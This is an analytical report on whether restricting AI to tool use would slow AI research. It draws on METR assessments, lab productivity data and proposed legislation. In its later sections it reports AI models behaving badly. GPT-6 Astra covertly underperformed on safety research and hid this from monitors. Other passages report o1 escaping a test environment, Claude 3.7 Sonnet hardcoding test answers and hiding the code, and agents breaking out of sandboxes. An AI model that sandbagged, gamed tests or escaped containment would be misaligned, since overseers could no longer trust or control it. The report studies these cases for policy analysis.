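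METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them. If so, a laboratory would do best to use an agent first and people afterwards. Suppose an agent gains 1% for the first $1,000 and only 0.2% for the next $1,000, while people cost $2,500 per 1%. The laboratory should switch to people after the first $1,000, having saved $1,500 on the first 1%. Under a tools-only rule, it might lose that saving, though people with a good tool might find the same easy improvements cheaply.

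The study did not measure how well people would do with AI help. METR thinks that people and AI working together could do much better than either alone, and says that an experiment to test this would be very informative but difficult to organise.

The July horizons already understate what the best agents can do. In November, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on a budget version of the speedrun and was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks for running models.

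Agents do worse where no program can score the result. METR's latest tests included asking models to design new evaluations of AI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

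Agents have had mixed results on whole research projects. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a study in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. After six days it had done substantial engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. Google's ScientistTwo, which uses the same model for coding and experiments, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning problems, and human reviewers rated a sample of its papers about as highly as accepted ones. The problems ScientistTwo worked on came with data and automatic scores, which probably explains part of the difference.

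If this pattern holds, a tools-only rule would hinder researchers most on problems where results can be scored quickly and automatically, because an agent can try hundreds of ideas on them unattended. It would hinder them less in choosing what to study, because people still have to do much of that themselves.

### When the researchers stepped aside

Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue University, also report that in early 2026 they assumed a close partnership would work best, with people supplying ideas and judgement and AI supplying speed. They built several generations of software for this, directing the research themselves and checking each result before the work continued. None of it got far enough for them to judge.

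Gusev and Bernal Neira then gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field or topic, a collection of papers, access to software, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. The agents, mostly running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, chose their own problems and reviewed one another's results. Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered prices. The researchers write that, with their earlier software, "our involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait for us".

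Their experience shows that current agents can produce a large amount of plausible theoretical research with almost no scientific direction. It is much weaker evidence about how much human involvement slows the work, because the two arrangements used different software and mostly different models, and nobody timed them on the same problem. The earlier software was also built around supervised agents, so the comparison is between two forms of agent mode. Researchers whose agents produced nothing would also have had less reason to write a paper about it.

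The amount of output also overstates the progress, because Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of it. They found no major scientific error in that part, but estimate that a full review would take them months. If agents need one month to produce results and people need six to check them, producing the results instantly would shorten the project only from seven months to six, as Amdahl's law implies. People in tool mode would produce results more slowly but check many of them along the way. A fair comparison would measure how long it takes to get a result that someone has good reason to trust.

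Human involvement could have a larger or smaller effect in AI research than in theoretical work. Automatic scoring favours unattended agents, but delays caused by people matter less when training runs are slow.

### The missing trial

Most of the evidence mixes tool mode with agent mode or leaves tool mode out:

| Evidence | How people used AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Tool mode | No AI | 56% less time |
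| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Both modes | No AI | 19% more time |
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | Both modes, with more use of agents | No AI | 4% to 18% less time, probably too low |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Both modes | Respondents' own guesses | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| METR's speedrun study, July 2026 | Agents alone | People without AI | Agents better value up to $3,000 at most |
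| METR's fixed task, November 2026 | People working with AI | An older model | 1.8 times the speed |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira, September 2026 | Agent mode, almost no direction | Their own supervised agents | Far more output, mostly unchecked |

No published trial appears to have tested tool mode on its own with a 2026 model, so nobody has measured the gap between tool mode and autonomous work, which affects how much time a tools-only rule would gain. A typical Claude Code session has about forty actions, so if a person needs a minute to carry out each one, tool mode adds roughly forty minutes. A session that would have saved three hours then saves two hours and twenty minutes, or 78% as much, while one that would have saved an hour saves only twenty minutes. The gap could therefore be small or large, depending on how much each action accomplishes.

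A proper trial would give AI researchers the same current model in two modes. In tool mode, the model could answer questions, suggest experiments and write code, but the participant would choose each step, run every command and paste in the results. In agent mode, the model could do all of this itself. Some participants would work without AI, and some agents would work without people. All would have the same budget for chips.

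The organisers would choose the tasks, so that participants could not hold back the ones that suit AI. Each participant would do different tasks in different modes, in random order, after enough practice to regain any lost skills. Some tasks would have automatic scores. For others, such as choosing the next experiment for a stalled project, experts would grade the answers without knowing which mode had produced them. The organisers would record working hours, elapsed time and spending separately, because an agent can save a researcher's time even when the experiment takes just as long.

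Estimates of T_tools and T_free could use the speed-ups measured in such a trial instead of invented ones. The trial should also include a looser version of tool mode, in which a participant can start a fixed program that runs hundreds of experiments. If that version sped up research almost as much as agent mode, a rule that allowed it would gain little time.

If times varied as much as they did for Becker and colleagues, a trial would need about 13 tasks per mode to have a good chance of detecting that agent mode is twice as fast as tool mode, and about 180 per mode to detect a difference of 20%. With three modes and two-hour tasks, the larger trial would take nearly 1,100 hours of work, or about $160,000 at $150 an hour, before the cost of chips. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* gives costs on a similar scale for a simpler design, about $10,000 to test each new model on 50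 one-hour tasks and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. Longer tasks would cost more, but some should last for weeks, because a two-hour task gives an agent little chance to go wrong unsupervised and a person little chance to change direction.

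## Records from AI companies of AI-assisted research

Anthropic and OpenAI have used AI in their own research for years, first through chat windows and code completion and later through agents, and both have published figures on the results. Their staff used several kinds of AI at once, so no figure measures tool mode alone. But the figures have dates, so readers can check whether research sped up when tools arrived or when agents did.

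### Nine-tenths of the code

In October 2026, Infobae reported, citing a securities filing, that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

The 90% figure measures who produced the text of the code, so an engineer who spends a morning working out what a change should do, describes it in three sentences and approves the result adds nothing to the human share. The figure may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude's share rose, if the company counted code that engineers copied from a chat window in 2023 as human-written.

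Thomas Kwa of METR examined an earlier version of the per-engineer figure. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026 (Kwa, 2026). The company divides the code by the number of people who wrote any in the previous twelve months, so the figure would fall if sales staff started coding occasionally and rise if occasional coders stopped. Kwa doubts that either effect was large. The 45-fold figure isn't quite comparable because its baseline is 2024 alone, but it is far above the trend, which Kwa expected to pass 10-fold by the end of June.

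Code output can grow faster than progress, partly because AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies in a project and a complete redo of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. According to tokenfeed, Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

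### From code to research

Kwa tried to work out how much more research an eightfold increase in code implies. In the simplest version of the calculation, a researcher's output rises by a factor

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time and AI speeds up nothing else, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

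Kwa then varied how easily coding and other work can replace each other. The result ranged only from 2.75 when substitution is difficult to 2.91 when it is easy. This stability is a mathematical coincidence that holds only when M is close to 7.4. With the newer figure of 45, the same equations give anything from 3.7 to 12, so the higher value of M is much weaker evidence about research.

Kwa's estimate for the eightfold increase falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up code of low importance, and to about 2 after also allowing for longer code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

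These figures describe researchers, who also need chips for their experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast. They would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double the pace of research.

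### Work that Claude led

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This comes closer than a count of code to measuring the difference between tool mode and agent mode, because leading a piece of work involves choosing its steps. But the raters belong to the same family as the system they rate and may apply the same criteria for what counts as leading. The share can also rise without people handing over any projects. If people lead 100 projects in both February and August, while Claude leads 1 in February and 35 in August, Claude's share rises from 1% to 26%. If the extra 34 projects are less important, the share overstates Claude's contribution.

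*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. A few months of model-rated data are weak evidence for such a forecast, especially if Claude began with the projects that were easiest to automate.

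In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a smaller survey that Anthropic had used in a February report on the risks of its models. It concluded that the results provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted missing answers as negative ones. METR's own trials had also shown that people judge their speed poorly.

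Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have risen. In April, it said the speedup was "well short" of a sustained doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In August, it said publicly that research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

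### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing, AI use and unreleased models' scores.

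METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

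METR's rough guess is that AI help caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.18, so AI help now multiplies it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. This figure compares AI's help now with its help in March 2024, not with having no AI at all, because Anthropic's researchers already had chat assistants then.

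The figure is close to what Kwa calculated in July from counts of code. But METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to.

Outsiders cannot check the central judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed this evidence because it could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding either.

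METR took no payment and disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public statements were therefore probably a few months out of date.

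### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different type of record in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and

loss = average of −ln p

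OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, on which a perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the later model 47%.

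In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

This does not mean that research at OpenAI goes seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in the later stages of training, which don't change a base model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Some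 of the sudden improvement in 2026 may therefore come from a decision to work on pretraining again.

The measurement may also be misleading. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Because the test consists of code, a model trained on more or better code could score better without predicting other text equally well.

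Anthropic followed in December with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data and units.

Pachocki thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as advances in mathematics did. A tools-only rule would let work on pretraining continue, though more slowly if people had to run the experiments.

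### Tools first, then agents, then acceleration

Set side by side, the records give a rough chronology:

| Period | How AI helped | Measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | Code completion, then chat assistants | No clear acceleration in OpenAI's loss |
| February 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Code; Claude's share of the code is in the low single digits | Still in METR's baseline period |
| Late 2025 | Code per contributor at Anthropic reaches 2.5 times its old level | Anthropic's models begin to improve faster |
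| Early 2026 | Code reaches 5.8 times its old level; Claude leads under 1% of research in February | OpenAI's loss begins to fall faster |
| Mid-2026 | Claude writes over 80% of the code in May and leads 26% of research in August | Anthropic's pace reaches about twice the old one by October |

The figure for Claude's share before the launch comes from vibecodehq's account of *When AI builds itself*. On the simplest reading of the chronology, tools alone did little to speed up AI research, and the large gains came only once agents could do the work. If so, T_tools is close to T_none, and a tools-only rule would preserve most of the delay that a ban on all AI help would achieve.

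Some evidence supports this. Chat assistants and code completion were in use for several years without producing a visible acceleration. Google's AlphaEvolve, a fixed loop around a language model, had shortened Gemini's training by 1% by 2025. METR's trial from early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

Tools may have helped even though the trend was steady, because AI research may get harder as the easy ideas run out, and tools might have kept the pace from falling. METR's baseline also starts after chat assistants had arrived, so its assessment can't show what difference they made. OpenAI's record goes back to 2022, but its flat stretch mostly reflects where the company chose to focus its work.

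The timing of AI help fits the later part of the acceleration better than the beginning. Anthropic's models started to improve faster after October 2025, but each came from research done months earlier, when agents still wrote a modest part of the code. METR therefore thinks causes other than AI help played a part in late 2025. Agents could not have been directing much of the research then either, since Claude still led less than 1% of it in February 2026. Any contribution they made at first came mostly from writing and running code for projects that people led. A tools-only rule would have slowed research less at that stage, when people could have run the code themselves, than in the summer of 2026, when Claude was leading a quarter of the work.

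### Other causes of the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power used for research also contributed. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, their employer has a strong incentive to buy them twice as many chips. Counting the growth in research computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

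In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect if labour and research computing power grow by the same factor. Applied to METR's estimate, this would make AI's share of the acceleration 55% of 80%, or 44%. AI help would then multiply the pace by about 1.26 instead of 1.6.

However, a company without agents might not have bought the extra chips, since it would have had fewer experiments to run on them. In that case, a tools-only rule would slow research both directly and by making chips less useful. Tadepalli instead favours limits on computing power for research, which would affect tools and agents alike.

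Better training data could also explain some of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given ability 12-fold, while newer model designs cut it only 3.7-fold. The experiments were small and ended before the acceleration of 2026, so they don't explain it. But if data still matters this much, tools that judge and filter documents could produce a good part of the gain.

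Epoch AI offers another explanation for earlier progress. It found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. These models reason at length before answering, which they can do in tool mode. They were already available for much of METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain all of the later speed-up, but the baseline therefore mixes two rates of progress, which makes any comparison with it less certain.

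The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that models got better and would have helped nearly as much in tool mode. A model that can work alone for hours also gives better answers in a chat window. One of Anthropic's own tests gives some support to this explanation. An automated reviewer running on Claude, which is a tool if it only comments on code, would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers had missed.

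Agent mode became useful because the models improved, so the two are not really separate causes and were bound to appear in the records together. The Next Web notes that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Running such a model in a loop saves little time, because somebody has to step in every few minutes. The length of the tasks that AI can reliably finish has since doubled about every four months.

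The records therefore set an upper limit on the benefit of a tools-only rule but do not show its actual size. Suppose that highly capable agents are 12 years away at Anthropic's old pace. If AI help multiplies that pace by 1.6, they are 7.5 years away, and a rule that returned researchers to the old pace would delay them by 4.5 years. With the estimate of 1.26, the delay would be 2.5 years. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers under the rule would have the models of 2026 instead of those of 2024. But if agents accelerate research much further, as METR considers possible, the delay would be longer.

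### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI will automatically speed up safety research at least as much as it speeds up the path to agents, as many people hope. OpenAI staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles in some of their safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

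GPT-6 Astra did not disclose that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The effect was associated with ethical doubts in the model. A conscientious person might also question some of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so AI systems do not inevitably have one.

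At these rates, if a laboratory divided its AI help equally between safety and capabilities, only 38% of the completed work would be in safety. To complete equal amounts of both, it would need to give safety 1.6 times as much help as capabilities. A laboratory that had not noticed the gap might conclude that the safety problems were harder than they are. The numbers come from one model and one set of tasks, but they show that equal access to AI does not guarantee equal progress.

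The finding supports Bengio and colleagues' case for using a system without goals in safety research, since such a system would have no doubts to act on. It gives less support to a tools-only rule that restricts how people use models but not how companies train them, because a model with the same weights could still give poor suggestions when used as a tool. People who carried out each step themselves would be more likely to notice if it dropped a working solution, but they could easily miss a good idea it never mentioned.

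## Rules and pauses that limit agents or AI-assisted research

A law or company policy can limit agents at four points: when a developer releases them, when a developer trains them, when researchers use AI in AI research, and when anyone seeks the necessary computing power. Which point it targets determines which ways of turning non-agentic AI into agents remain available.

| Rule on | Help with AI research | Designing the training setup | Writing the agent's code | Adding an outer loop |
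|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing agents | Open | Open | Open | Open, except in products for sale |
| Training agents | Open | Closed at the last step | Open | Open |
| Using AI in AI research | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Computing power | Slower | Slower | Open | Open for existing tools |

A ban on releasing agents does the least to stop companies from building and using them. A company could still use non-agentic AI tools to design and train an agent, then run thousands of copies on its own research, as long as it did not release them.

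Under a ban on training agents, a tool could write a reward function, but nobody could use that function to train an agent. Deciding which training the ban covers is hard. A developer can use the same bug and the same tests to train a model that writes a repair in a single output or a model that works through forty steps. The first model is a tool, but its training will also make it a better agent once somebody runs it in a loop.

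Of these rules, only a ban on using AI in AI research would stop AI tools from speeding up the field as a whole. It would also slow safety research, and people could still write the outer loop themselves in ten lines of code.

Limits on computing power don't require anybody to define an agent. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Existing centres would keep running, so laboratories would be close to the situation Eth and Davidson analysed, in which software improves while the stock of chips stays fixed.

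### The case for permitting tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made the most detailed case for restricting agents and permitting tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Systems with only one or two of these traits would remain legal, including powerful general tools that do not act on their own. Aguirre thinks they could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AI.

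The proposal's rules would apply even if AI tools became agents. It would cap the computation used to train any model at 10²⁷ operations, and the rate at which a system runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence.

These measures would limit the strength of a converted tool but would not prevent the conversion. Suppose a developer lawfully trains a predictor with nearly 10²⁷ operations. If adaptation accounts for a thousandth of the total, as in Barak's estimate for early chatbots, turning the predictor into an agent takes only about 10²⁴ more. A fixed cap also becomes looser as methods improve. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from newer data and model designs multiply, a model trained at the cap in 2025 would match one that would have needed 44 times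 as much computation in 2019. Tools that speed up AI research would loosen the cap faster.

Aguirre's three properties also leave a gap. An agent that does only AI research is highly autonomous and intelligent, but its developer could describe it as narrow.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) for a different limit, based on whether people can control an AI. He uses "tool AI" for any AI that people can control, including self-driving cars, although these choose and carry out their own actions. Under his proposal, governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for medicines and aircraft, and companies would have to show that a system met them before selling it. Since nobody can yet show how to control an AI that outperforms people at everything, the standards would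 halt its development without a special ban.

Tegmark responds to the worry about cheating by arguing that governments have their own reasons to enforce such standards. A country whose companies lose control of an AI is among the first to suffer, so the United States and China would each want to restrain their own developers even without a treaty. This is convincing only if both governments believe the danger is real. The standards would also have to test what a tool can do once a customer runs it in a loop, since a company could easily show that it controls a program that only prints text.

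Bengio and colleagues concede more to the critics, since they rely on guardrails, security and legislation to keep people from turning their Scientist AI into an agent.

### Can anyone police the line?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. Its online supplement *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues against relying on tools. Developers cannot choose exactly what kind of AI system training produces, so wanting a docile tool is not enough to get one. Training that rewards success on harder and longer tasks also tends to produce systems that take more initiative.

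Examples in the supplement include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes made programs pass tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Users reported that Claude then hid some of this code in other files.

However, the developers or users had already given these systems a loop and a task. The cases show that a model able to act can do things nobody requested, but not that a model that prints an answer and stops will start running commands. They are stronger evidence that an agent can inherit unwanted tendencies from the tool it is made from, which a regulator who looked only for loops would miss.

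The supplement's commercial argument, that companies build agents because customers and investors want them, is harder to answer. A law can change this incentive for products, but an outer loop used inside a laboratory is hard to tell apart from any other small program, and a company could formally comply by having employees routinely click "approve".

Inspectors could detect such a pretence fairly easily if it happened on a large scale. If a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock and each takes an action every ten seconds, they take 8.64 million actions a day. A person who spends a minute on each action can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so properly reviewing every action would take 18,000 people. An inspector with access to the logs and the staff list would notice if the company had far fewer. METR's staff have already studied internal data at Anthropic, so access of this kind is possible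 when a company agrees to it.

The critics are therefore right about individuals and small groups, who can run a loop around a stolen or published model without leaving such records. They are less convincing about the large companies that do most of the leading research. A tools-only rule enforceable only against large companies would still delay agents, but it would depend on preventing everyone else from getting the best models.

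### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law. Perrigo (2026) describes a similar effort in the United Kingdom in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

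The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill's sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, could cover the larger model in this report's opening example, which writes a training script and stops, if it were capable enough. The bill's definitions depend mostly on what a system can do. One defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people can easily modify to do so. It does not require goals or autonomous action, so a sufficiently capable question-answering system would qualify. So would a tool that needs only a loop to reach that level.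 A second definition applies to systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which fits agents better than tools because a tool only plans.

A code-writing tool far short of superintelligence could violate the provisions on "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban covers deployment inside a company, so a laboratory could not avoid it by using a model only internally.

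A tool that made researchers much faster would fall under "greatly accelerate", although the bill leaves it to regulators and courts to decide how much acceleration is enough. The trait depends on what a model can do rather than how people use it. If a model could automate research once somebody added a loop, its owner would have trouble showing that it lacked the capacity, even though a lawyer might argue that the tool cannot "automate" research because a person still runs each experiment.

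On this reading, the bill is much stricter than a tools-only rule. It would forbid the best research tools along with the agents, and probably a mature Scientist AI too. That would close the routes through research, training design and code, and make the outer loop less dangerous by removing the strongest models someone could put inside it. But safety research and other sciences would lose the help that such models could give.

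The bill's test applies to each system separately, so companies could have a way around it. Suppose a company uses ten narrow tools, each of which makes research 7% faster. No single tool speeds up research much, but if the gains multiply, the ten together make it nearly twice as fast (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Drexler's collection of AI services would work much like this.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill punishes systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. It also notes that the bill's sponsors said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. Supporters of a pause may see this as an advantage, but it makes the bill a poor model for a rule meant to allow useful tools.

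### Banning recursive self-improvement

Casar has since called for a narrower measure. In early November, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the term only once and does not define it.

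Representative Ro Khanna has similar plans. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that his planned Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has put safeguards in place. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary.

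The effect of any such law on tools would depend almost entirely on its definition of self-improvement:

| Definition | Covers a tool that writes a training script? | Covers an agent that runs experiments people have planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI models to improve the next generation of AI models | Yes | Yes |
| AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI | Probably not, because a person does the repeating | Perhaps |
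| AI that builds its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement or understanding | No | No |

The first and last definitions come from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and mark the ends of what he describes as a broad spectrum. The first would cover using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years. A ban that broad would affect nearly every AI researcher. The last would not affect current practice, since by Anthropic's own estimate people still led about three-quarters of its research in August. If legislators want to slow the acceleration that METR measured, they need a definition somewhere in the middle, where tools and agents are hardest to tell apart.

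### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is in force, and its definition of an AI system covers non-agentic tools. Under Article 3, an AI system may have "varying levels of autonomy" and may produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that writes code on request produces content, so it is an AI system whether or not it pursues goals.

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can consider autonomy, among other factors, when deciding whether other models belong in the group, but a large code-writing model would qualify on computation alone. The Act's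 preamble also lists models "training other models" among the risks to consider.

The EU AI Act's exemptions matter more for using non-agentic AI to build agents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. It also excludes models made and used solely for scientific research. The preamble adds that a developer's own model generally falls outside the rules if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

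Suppose a company trains a code-writing tool, never sells it, and uses it to build a powerful agent. On the most natural reading, the Act would not cover that use of the tool, and would apply to the agent only when the company was ready to release it. One counterargument is that the tool is essential to the agent, which is a product for others. Another is that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from development, which is hard to do if everything before release is exempt. But the company would still have a respectable legal argument that the Act does not cover its research tools.

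The issue became urgent in 2026, when AI agents from several companies escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well. The Act currently regulates mainly the release of AI systems and leaves much internal research unrestricted, whether it uses tools or agents.

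### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to work such as alignment.

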